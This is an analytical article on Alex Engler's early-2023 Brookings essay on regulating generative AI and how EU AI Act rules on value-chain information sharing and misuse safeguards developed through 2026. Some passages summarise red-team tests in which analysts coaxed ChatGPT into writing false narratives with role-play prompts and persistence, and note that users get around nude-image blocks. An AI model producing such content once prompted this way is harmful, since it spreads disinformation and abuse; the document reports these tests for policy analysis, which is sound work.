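# Alex Engler's early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT

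## What did Engler argue in early 2023, and what was he responding to?

*Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT* is a short policy essay by Alex Engler, a researcher on AI and government. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published it on 21 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Engler asked what governments could reasonably require of the companies behind such systems. He distinguished errors in legitimate products from the harm people deliberately do with a model, and proposed a modest remedy for each.

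Engler was a data scientist before he became a policy analyst. According to ITIF's profile *Alex Engler*, he had worked at the research organisations MDRC and the Urban Institute. He then spent October 2021 to March 2022 away from Brookings on a Fulbright-Schuman award, studying the EU's plans for AI at a university in Berlin and at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. When the essay appeared, he was a Fellow at Brookings and an Associate Fellow at CEPS, and he taught AI policy at Georgetown University. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's biography *Alex C. Engler* also lists these posts. He later worked on AI policy at the White House and on democracy and technology at the National Security Council. By 2025 he was executive director of a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025).

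### The terms of the debate

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video, while older systems typically produce a score or choose between set options. Many generative models are also general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. "Foundation model" means much the same. One example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which the software company GitHub adapted into Copilot, a tool that writes code. Here, OpenAI is the model developer and GitHub is the downstream developer. An organisation that uses a finished AI system in its work, such as an employer with hiring software, is a deployer. EU officials call the whole sequence the AI value chain.

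Downstream developers often use a model through an API, sending inputs over the internet and getting outputs back without ever holding a copy of the model. Engler (2022) pointed out in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that OpenAI and the large cloud companies were selling their models this way.

The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Engler wrote, sorts uses of AI by risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four tiers. The Act bans some uses, places most of its obligations on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for limited-risk uses such as chatbots, and imposes no specific duties on the rest. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education or credit, or as safety components of certain regulated products. Gstrein and colleagues observe that general-purpose models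 fit this scheme badly because the tiers depend on a system's purpose, and these models have no single purpose.

### Brussels in the winter of 2022–23

That misfit was under debate in Brussels when the essay came out. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its 108-page text used the word "chatbot" only once, according to *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a spring 2023 Reuters report by Coulter and Mukherjee. By January 2023, ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft was already giving some users of its search engine a version of OpenAI's technology, and a member of Congress had read AI-generated text on the House floor.

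EU member states were arguing about general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. The common position they adopted in the Council of the EU on 6 December 2022 covered cases where a general-purpose system becomes part of a high-risk one. The governments agreed that model developers should have some duties but put off deciding which. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, summarised the position as a demand to regulate such models like high-risk systems. According to the Council's more guarded press release (2022), only "certain requirements" would apply, and a later implementing act, written after consultation and an impact assessment, would specify how.

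The European Parliament had no position yet. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the bill, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. The Commission was more eager. *ChatGPT in the spotlight* (Hurst, 2023) reported on 6 February that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wanted OpenAI to cooperate closely with downstream developers of high-risk systems to help them comply with the law. Engler's essay, published two weeks later, centred on a similar idea. On 14 March, Tudorache and his co-leader Brando Benifei reversed course and proposed external audits of general-purpose models for performance, predictability and safety. By mid-April members of the Parliament were hurriedly rewriting the draft.

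When Engler wrote, two of the three EU institutions had taken up general-purpose models, but nobody had settled the details. He had already objected in November 2022 that the Council was focused too much on one type of model and too little on how companies used AI in sensitive areas.

### From mimicry to two kinds of risk

Engler begins by defining generative systems as those that aim to produce pleasing images, compelling text or coherent audio by matching patterns in their training data. A more traditional system, by contrast, might estimate which advertisement a person is most likely to click. He attributes ChatGPT's fame more to how easily the public could use it than to any extraordinary ability, and he lists it alongside image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 and audio models such as Google's MusicLM.

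Engler then states the essay's premise, that "this impressive mimicry is not the same as comprehension." His best evidence is a test of DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, in Conwell and Ullman's *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). The two Harvard psychologists wrote 75 plain prompts around 15 basic relations, some physical ("a box on a knife") and some between agents (one figure helping another). They took the first 18 images DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt and asked 169 people to pick out the ones that matched it. On average, people accepted about 22% of the images, and 17% where the relation was physical. Engler cites the result for "on", where people accepted just over a quarter of the images, and notes that the rates for "under" and "in" were lower.

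The variation between prompts is more telling than the averages. Agreement between image and prompt averaged 87% for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". A system that understood "touching" should do about equally well on both. Conwell and Ullman suggest that DALL-E 2 succeeded where its training images happened to contain the scene, which is very close to what Engler means by mimicry.

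His evidence on text is thinner. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's list of ChatGPT's failures, which include counting to four, doing one-digit arithmetic in simple word problems and following the order of events in a story. The list shows that these failures happened, but not how often. He also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who warned against relying on ChatGPT for anything important, and the media site CNET, which used generative models to write financial articles that contained many errors.

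Engler's argument begins to rely on the premise that a model can write convincingly without knowing much about the world when he discusses CNET. Text from such a model suits jobs in which accuracy hardly matters, such as marketing copy, disinformation and harassment. For disinformation and harassment, the convincing tone is the whole attraction. Where accuracy does matter, the same model will produce mistakes that sound confident. Engler therefore separates malicious use from commercial risk and says that each probably needs its own policy.

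Engler attributes commercial risk mostly to developers' incomplete knowledge. The model developer cannot see everything that others do with its model, and the downstream developer, which had no part in making the model, may overrate it. Because neither has a full view of the finished system, errors become more likely. This worries him little for clothing recommendations or a writing assistant whose output a person checks, but it does concern him in hiring, education, health care and access to financial services. He points to companies that were already moving towards high-stakes uses, such as KeeperTax, which adapted OpenAI's models to find tax-deductible expenses. To reduce the risk, he argues that model developers should share information with downstream developers, up to and including the model itself.

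Malicious use covers fraud, targeted harassment, disinformation and non-consensual pornography. In one case Engler cites, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $240,000. He expects such harm to be harder to prevent, since the people responsible are scammers, anonymous harassers or hostile governments. To reduce it, he proposes requiring companies that sell access to models to run some form of risk management.

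Engler mentions the harms that arise while a company is building a model only in a footnote, though he acknowledges that his two categories of harm are not the only ones. The footnote lists copyright infringement, which the picture agency Getty had alleged against Stability AI; the use of poorly paid workers to label disturbing data; and the growing incentive to collect data on a massive scale. This part of the essay dated fastest. Within ten weeks, copyright had become central to the EU negotiations, and members of the Parliament had agreed on a draft that would make companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, as Coulter and Mukherjee reported. The essay therefore gave readers little warning of one of the main disputes over the coming legislation.

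Engler wrote that neither remedy is a "panacea", and he ranked the whole subject below other gaps in US law. He urged governments to keep their rules flexible because so much remained to be learned. He also doubted whether "generative AI" was the right category, and wondered whether policymakers should consider language, image and audio models separately. The EU's legislators eventually shared this doubt, but they did not divide models by the kind of output they produce. According to Gstrein and colleagues, they dropped generative AI and foundation models as separate categories in the final AI Act and wrote the rules for general-purpose models, which are defined by how many tasks they can perform.

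The essay discloses at the end that Microsoft gives money to Brookings, including to the programme in which Engler worked, and that Google is an unrestricted donor. It says that no donation influenced the findings. Both companies sell access to generative models, so both had a stake in how those models were regulated. Engler's proposals would have added to their obligations, and he names their cloud businesses among those that might have to manage risk. He also criticises Microsoft for putting the technology into its search engine despite its known unreliability.

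### The premise in 2026

Engler described what models could comprehend in early 2023, and several of his claims are now out of date. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated the image test on DALL-E 2's successor, DALL-E 3, using the same 75 prompts, 25 of them slightly reworded. Average agreement rose above 80% for "on", "in" and "near", where DALL-E 2 had stayed below 40%. Scores dropped when they reversed the roles in the prompts, so that a rabbit chased a tiger. Most prompts that combined two relations also did poorly. The number in Engler's essay therefore did not hold for DALL-E 3, but the explanation behind it, that the model relies on familiar scenes, still held to some extent. DALL-E 3 is now an old model too, so its failures are weak evidence about current ones.

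Engler's arithmetic examples have aged worse. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Engler's phrase for what ChatGPT's designers had built, "string words together in a likely order", is no longer a useful description of a model that can prove new theorems.

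But models still get simple practical facts wrong. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on a study of seven AI services. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in the study's October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, separately found a similar rate in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), with 12% of answers to general questions in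 English outdated or inaccurate.

These errors seem to have a different source from the ones Engler described. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that when *The Washington Post* had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides, the mistakes often came from websites the chatbots cited, some of which appeared to be AI-written. One guide, for an address in Missouri, included a Senate race that did not exist. A model that can count correctly will still mislead a voter if it relies on an inaccurate page. Engler's explanation has therefore weakened, but his practical warning that fluent text is no sign of accurate text still holds.

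Two of Engler's points depend on models being weak. He expects downstream developers to overestimate what they are buying, and he thinks generative AI is better suited to marketing than to work where truth matters. Both points become less convincing as models improve, faster in some fields than in others. His worry about malicious use becomes stronger, because malicious use relies on convincing output and better models produce more of it.

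The core of the commercial argument depends only on the model developer and the company using the model each lacking information the other has. A company that builds a language model into software for ranking job applicants does not know what data the developer trained the model on or how it performed in testing, and the developer does not know what the software does with the model's output. This is true however capable the model is. The gap is less harmful when models make fewer errors, but companies are then also more tempted to use them for important decisions, so it is hard to say whether the total risk rises or falls.

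The voting study contains a small example. McQue reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface (API). The nonprofit behind the study said it got comparable results on the public website. If Anthropic is even partly right, a business that builds on Claude through the API may be getting a less protected system than the one its staff tried in a browser, and would need Anthropic to tell it so.

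## What should model developers share with the companies that build on their models?

Engler's case for sharing starts from the gap in knowledge between the model developer and the downstream developer. Each company can test its own part, but some errors appear only when the parts work together. In the Brookings essay, he warns policymakers that systems made by several organisations may therefore carry more risk. He gives no figures showing that such systems fail more often, so his argument rests on reasoning about what each company can know.

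The gap matters more when people are less likely to notice a mistake. GitHub's Copilot suggests code to programmers, who can read and reject it. KeeperTax's customers are less likely to catch a wrong deduction, since many people buy tax software because they don't know the rules. The same is true for customers of DoNotPay, a company that offered automated legal advice based on OpenAI's models, "dubiously" in Engler's view. In the high-stakes decisions that worry Engler most, the people affected may have no chance to notice a mistake. For example, a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model scored the application, let alone that the score was wrong.

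### How the proposal changed

Engler had worked out most of this before ChatGPT appeared. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a CEPS paper, Engler and Renda (2022) objected that the Commission's draft assumed a simple chain in which one company builds a system and another uses it. They described seven arrangements that companies actually used.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can examine the system? |
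|---|---|---|
| A company builds and uses its own system | Software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff | That company |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The client, which may not fully understand it |
| A vendor sells access through an application or API | Commercial facial recognition | The vendor; clients see only inputs and outputs |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the client's data | Software for setting college tuition prices | Neither: the vendor has the code, the client has the data |
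| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning in use | Voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa | Mainly the vendor, though clients' data can change the system |
| One developer trains a model and another retrains it | A chatbot adapted to insurance questions | The second developer, which holds the model |
| One developer combines several systems | Software that monitors students during exams | The combining developer, as far as its suppliers allow |

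To decide who should be responsible for a risk, Engler and Renda used the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to identify and reduce it. A general-purpose model may have no such party, because the developer knows the model and the downstream developer knows the use. They therefore advised the EU to discourage API access in high-risk systems, without banning it. Legislators could require model developers to work with downstream developers before and after a product's release, or encourage them to sell the model itself with thorough documentation.

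Beyond that, they wanted only "soft commitments" from model developers, such as a voluntary code of conduct and a statement of the uses each developer considered safe. They rejected a separate conformity assessment (the formal check that a product meets legal requirements) for every foreseeable use, because no developer could anticipate them all.

Six weeks later, in a November 2022 article, Engler took a harder line. He argued that anyone selling a model for hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to transfer it to the buyer, with documentation of the data and training. The rule would cover every pre-trained model in high-risk use, so legislators would not have to define "general-purpose". Once the buyer had the model, it could take full legal responsibility, and regulators would deal with a single company.

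By February 2023, Engler no longer proposed requiring developers to hand over their models. In the Brookings essay, he says only that doing so "may be" the best case, and he does not explain the change. He asks developers who doubt that a model suits high-stakes work to say so and forbid such uses in their terms of service. Developers who allow these uses should share operational information and test results. They could also offer better testing tools and charge less for testing, or nothing. Near the end, Engler mentions "information sharing obligations" but does not specify which of these measures the law should impose.

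### What a company can test through an API

A small company that sells software for ranking job applicants might send each CV and a job description to a language model through an API and get back a score. To look for bias, the company could take 1,000 CVs, make 20 versions of each with names that suggest different sexes and ethnic backgrounds, and score every version against 10 job descriptions, which would take 200,000 queries. If the scores change when only the name changes, the company has found a problem without help from the model developer.

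Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. If each query contains 1,500 tokens and each answer 100, the test uses 300 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the test costs $800, with $600 for input and $200 for output. A model that produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $4,000.

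Engler argued in 2022 that charging by the amount of data discourages extensive and routine testing. On these assumptions, the cost would hardly stop a company from testing before a launch, but it would add up if the company tested again after every update. Limits on the number or rate of requests, which Engler and Renda also mention, could be a bigger obstacle.

Access is the more serious problem. An API customer generally cannot remove parts of a model to see what changes, or alter it freely to make it more robust. Engler and Renda were too pessimistic in also listing red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, among the methods that API customers are unlikely to be able to use effectively. Conwell and Ullman used only DALL-E 2's images to show how badly it handled simple relations.

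But the CV company cannot learn from outputs alone why a name changes the score, whether the developer trained the model on the same CVs, or what the developer found in its own tests. The company may detect a bias that it cannot remove. It also typically cannot see the supplier's logs, which it might need to investigate a complaint. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, makes this point in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. A model developer could provide much of this information through documents and a better testing service, without handing over the model.

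### The case against handing over the model

Engler expected developers to resist transferring their models, since an API lets them charge continuously and protects their intellectual property. He called this "not a good enough argument" when so much was at stake for the people affected. His response is convincing if transfer prevents serious errors that less drastic measures would not. For the CV tool, the developer's test results and some technical help would probably provide most of the benefit.

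A developer also loses control over a model when it transfers a copy. It can correct a model behind an API for all its customers at once and cut off a customer who abuses it, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's computers. A licence can forbid the buyer to misuse the copy, but it will not deter someone who steals it. This loss of control creates a conflict within the Brookings essay, because Engler's remedy for malicious use includes monitoring users and suspending repeat offenders, which only a company that runs the model can do.

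Engler conceded in November 2022 that transferring a model would probably make misuse "mildly worse". He called the effect mild because he then believed that no intervention at the level of the model could prevent such harm. Just over three months later, he recommended several such interventions, including filtering the training data and checking outputs, and expected them to be moderately effective together. If his later view is right, a developer that transfers a model gives up more ability to prevent misuse than he first assumed.

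Engler and Renda recognised that some models need massive hardware to work properly. A small software company that received such a model might be unable to run it, let alone examine it.

Other writers put more of the burden on the model's developer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should be assigned according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer chooses the training data, architecture and built-in safeguards, and can foresee some general failures, such as a language model's tendency to produce toxic text. Teichmann therefore gives the developer duties of transparency and safety, and makes those who adapt or deploy the model responsible for the risks of a particular use.

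Engler had objected to the Council's similar approach in 2022, arguing that good design cannot guarantee a model's safety or fairness in every application. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Testing a general model cannot show that a CV tool built on it is fair, so somebody has to test the tool itself. But if the bias comes from the training data, only the model's developer can remove it at the source.

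### What EU law requires

The EU imposed duties on both model developers and the companies that build on their models. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). They cover any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

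The central duty, in Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, is to give companies that intend to build a model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, makes this duty subject to trade secret protection. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the information to cover at least the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and size, the inputs and outputs it handles, the tools for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of the data used to develop it.

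Annex XII does not list test results. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, but they only have to give that record to regulators, on request. So the CV company has no automatic right to the test results Engler asked developers to share. It could still argue from the broad wording of Article 53(1)(b) that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some of those results.

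The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form, and developers may rely on the code to show they comply with Article 53. Schnurr considers the form a good starting point for companies building high-risk systems. He adds that they may need more, because the form covers all general-purpose models, including those nobody uses for high-risk purposes.

The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole authority to supervise general-purpose models, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate models, ask for corrections or a recall, and fine the developer. It generally supervises a finished system only when the same corporate group made both the system and the model, so national authorities would oversee a CV tool from an independent company. They too can request the developer's test records,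 so regulators could in principle examine both the model and the tool, even though neither company sees the whole system.

Further duties apply when the finished system is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, rewrote the relevant parts of Article 25. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that the aim was to extend duties of cooperation to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. Two paragraphs are relevant here, and they bind different companies.

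Paragraph 2 concerns the provider of an AI system that another company turns into a high-risk one. If the CV company repurposed a finished office chatbot to rank applicants, it would become the legal provider of the new system, and the chatbot's original provider would have to help it comply. Under the amended text, that help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

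This comes close to what Engler wanted, but under paragraph 2 the original provider does not have to share anything more if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Engler presented such a restriction as the least a developer with doubts should do.

Paragraph 4, on suppliers, is the one that applies if the CV company builds directly on a model through an API. The two companies must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the CV company needs to comply fully with the Act. The paragraph now lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide. Schnurr, writing shortly before the amendment became law, read the older word "components" as including models, so the change may only make this explicit. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

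Article 99(4)(da), a new point in the Act's list of punishable breaches, covers both paragraphs. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two.

Neither Article 53 nor the amended Article 25 requires a developer to hand over its model. Targeted access could mean a more capable API or a supervised testing environment. Under the Act's recitals, sharing should not compromise a supplier's trade secrets, and Schnurr suggests that these may include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The EU has therefore adopted much of the middle of Engler's list and left the most ambitious item for companies to negotiate.

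### Who has to sign an agreement?

Paragraph 4 is hard to apply when more than two companies are involved. Schnurr gives the example of a high-risk system built on one company's chatbot, which itself runs on another company's model. The paragraph seems to require a separate agreement with each supplier, but the maker of the high-risk system may have no dealings with the model developer. The problem is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks using outside tools. An agent may use a search engine or another web service while running, and the service's operator may not know it has become a supplier to a high-risk system such as a hiring tool.

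Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain through existing contracts, so that each company deals only with its direct suppliers. That is more practical, but paragraph 4 does not clearly oblige a model developer to answer questions from the chatbot company in the middle. The information shared at each step would depend on what the two companies had agreed, and a large supplier has little reason to offer a small customer generous terms.

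It is also unclear whether a supplier can opt out, since paragraph 4 has no exception like the one in paragraph 2. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. He thinks they should also be able to refuse requests that are not necessary for a specific legal obligation, but that broader requests are justified for components that affect the system's risks more. Under his approach, the CV company could ask its model developer for a lot of information, because the model produces the score.

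He suggests that suppliers disclose the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party, which could check it without passing it on. This would address much of the trade-secret objection, though he acknowledges that paragraph 4 provides no separate legal basis for it. Several of these proposals would limit suppliers' duties. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the paper, and Microsoft is a major supplier of AI models. The AI Office may answer some of the questions itself. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the office was preparing guidelines.

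### Sharing before the final system is regulated

Engler wrote that sharing information "only really works if the final system is itself regulated". Otherwise, a downstream developer could ignore even excellent documentation. He expected the AI Act to meet this condition in the EU, but for now it does not.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that the duties to cooperate are in the same part of the Act as the high-risk rules, so those duties, and in practice the fines for breaching them, start on the same dates.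 A model developer must already give the CV company the information in Annex XII, but until the high-risk rules apply, the Act does not require the company to do the risk management it would need that information for. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the company.

Two of Engler's examples, software that finds tax deductions for consumers and software that gives them legal advice, may never meet the condition because neither appears to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Their makers will receive general documentation under Article 53 but will not be entitled to the additional help in Article 25.

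Existing products also get an exemption. If a company starts selling its CV tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to that tool after December unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, and API customers often have to replace it because developers retire old models. A company with its own copy could keep the old model running and so keep the exemption. The model transfer that Engler favoured would then help the company stay outside the rules on which his proposal depends.

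## What can companies be required to do against malicious use?

In November 2022, Engler ruled out preventing malicious use at the level of the model because people could adapt even a well-designed one. Anyone could retrain a language model on posts from the forum 4chan, he wrote, or adapt an image generator to make pornography from a person's photos. He left the problem to content moderation and to laws like the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates social networks, app stores, search engines and other online intermediaries. He was also unsure how a company could sell a general-purpose model and still run a risk management system for it.

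In the Brookings essay three months later, Engler aimed his risk management proposal at companies that sell API access, such as OpenAI and Stability AI, and at the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He was less firm about including companies that offer software as an online service, such as Adobe with Photoshop.

Engler does not explain why he changed his mind, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2022 he was writing about models that companies hand over to their customers, while in 2023 he was writing mainly about companies that keep the model and answer requests one at a time. Such a company can refuse a request or close an account, whatever the model is capable of. He had also lowered the goal from preventing the harm to reducing it.

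### Five places to intervene

A company can start by filtering its training data. OpenAI had reviewers label images that showed graphic violence or sexual content, trained a small model on their labels, and used it to find such images in the much larger collection meant for DALL-E 2. A generator trained on few such images should be worse at making them. The method requires people to review disturbing material, and Engler cites a *Time* report that workers in Kenya earned only $2 an hour categorising disturbing text for OpenAI.

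A company can also train its model with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers that would get higher ratings. Engler cites DeepMind research in which this method made a language model moderately more truthful. Greater truthfulness does little to stop a scammer, who wants the model to lie. But developers can use the same method to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is now a standard safeguard.

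Once the model is in use, the company can check its inputs and outputs. The kind of small model that filtered DALL-E 2's training images can also check the images users upload and the ones the generator produces. The company can also set limits in its terms of service, flag requests that suggest banned use, and suspend users who keep making them.

Engler's last option is to identify generated content after it has left the company, for example with a watermark. He considered this the least developed of the five.

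### How much would these measures stop?

Engler's evidence that safeguards fail comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. Its analysts gave ChatGPT leading prompts on 100 false narratives, often asking it to write as a known conspiracy theorist or a state news agency (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023, *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*). ChatGPT produced false or misleading text for 80 of them. Like NewsGuard, Engler reports this as 80% of the time, but the figure counts narratives, not attempts. Some narratives took as many as five tries, so ChatGPT refused more often than the figure suggests, and the analysts often succeeded by persisting.

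A filter works much better against persistent offenders if the company also suspends their accounts. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of banned requests and every attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the company suspends the account after the third blocked request, the chance falls to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Real results would probably be worse, because offenders can open new accounts and learn from refusals.

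Engler compared the measures to content moderation, where even the best systems stop only some of the banned material. The comparison implies that regulators should judge a company by how far its system reduces misuse, not by whether one harmful image got through. It is too generous in one respect, because an AI company cannot retrieve an image that a user has saved, whereas a social network can delete a post that its filters missed.

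NewsGuard's later figures are lower, but they come from a different test. Leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them just over 28% of the time (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Part of the rise in 2025 came from developers making chatbots decline fewer prompts and giving them access to the web, which made them more useful but also more likely to pass on falsehoods, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

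These audits are weaker evidence about malicious use than the 2023 test, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim from a website has made an error, whereas one that writes propaganda to order has failed to stop misuse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) illustrates the difference. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Meanwhile, at least one pro-Kremlin site was publishing more articles because propagandists were writing them with generative AI.

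### Models that anyone can download

In a footnote to the Brookings essay, Engler limits his proposal to commercial developers and excludes the open-source release of models. He had explained why in an August 2022 Brookings article, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, which criticised the Council's plans. He argued that researchers needed models they could take apart, and had used them to study bias and measure AI's carbon emissions. Open models also gave people outside the large technology companies some influence over the field. His best example was Bloom, a language model that more than 900 researchers built to work in 46 human languages. He argued that liability would discourage such projects, especially if a company whose product had caused a disaster could sue the underlying model's developers. He preferred to regulate a model only when somebody used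 it for something risky, such as hiring.

This works well for commercial risk, because an employer or a software company is easy to find and has something to lose, but poorly for malicious use, where the user may be anonymous and is often already breaking the law. In an exchange with Engler that VentureBeat reported, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what would happen when private individuals downloaded Stable Diffusion or GPT-4chan, a model trained on forum posts, and used it to flood online spaces with toxic content. She also pointed out that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly.

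Engler replied that developers could release their models outside the EU, and that a well-built model that met every requirement could still do harm in the wrong hands. He noted that software for automating web browsers, which helps people create fake accounts, had been public for at least 20 years. He was right about the Council's draft, since requirements for accuracy and documentation would not stop a harasser. Filtering the training data can make misuse harder, because its effect remains after someone downloads the model. A user can train the model further on the missing material, but that takes data, skill and computing power.

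A company can no longer monitor a model once it leaves the company's computers, as it does with model transfer, and the new user can switch off checks on outputs. Engler had written that open-source developers could not possibly monitor and prevent misuse after release. He used this to argue against holding them liable, but it is also a reason to expect abusers to choose open models. This left a large gap in his proposal. He named Stability AI among the API companies that might have to manage risk, yet anyone could download its Stable Diffusion model, so a harasser whom the company suspended could keep using it on their own computer.

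The AI Act's exemptions for open-source AI are narrower than the one Engler wanted. Under Article 53(2), developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public need not prepare documentation for regulators or downstream developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency requirements.

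### The ban on nudification systems

The most direct EU rules on misuse are two bans that the European Parliament and Council added to Article 5(1) of the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. They have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Some earlier summaries use the number "(ha)", which differs from the adopted text. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

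Apps that "undress" people in photos had been spreading for years, but they drew the most public attention early in 2026, when users of a mainstream product, the Grok chatbot built into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexualised deepfakes, some of them of children (Koever, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images in the thousands and says the ban became known in the negotiations as the "Grok amendment".

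Article 5(1a) limits how the ban applies to the provider of a system. The provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports. A general image generator is therefore legal if its safeguards are good enough, while a nudification app needs the consent of the people depicted.

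Recital 12, in the explanatory text before the articles, lists examples of safeguards. Most of them match the measures Engler described in 2023.

| Engler's point of intervention | Examples in recital 12 | Effect on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data cleaning | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Model development | Refusal training | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
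| Review of outputs | Output controls, prompt guardrails, content filters | Depends on the person running the model |
| Monitoring of users | Usage restrictions, abuse detection | Mostly lost |
| Detection of generated content | None; Article 50(2) requires marking separately | Depends on the person running the model |

The recital also mentions "notice and action", the DSA's term for procedures that let people report illegal content and have a company deal with it. Engler did not list this, although it fits his comparison with content moderation. The recital's definition of an adequate safeguard fits the comparison too. A safeguard must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is easier to meet than the article's "reliably prevent", and courts may have to decide how much failure the law allows. Koever notes that OpenAI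 and Google block requests for nude images of real people, but that users can get around the blocks.

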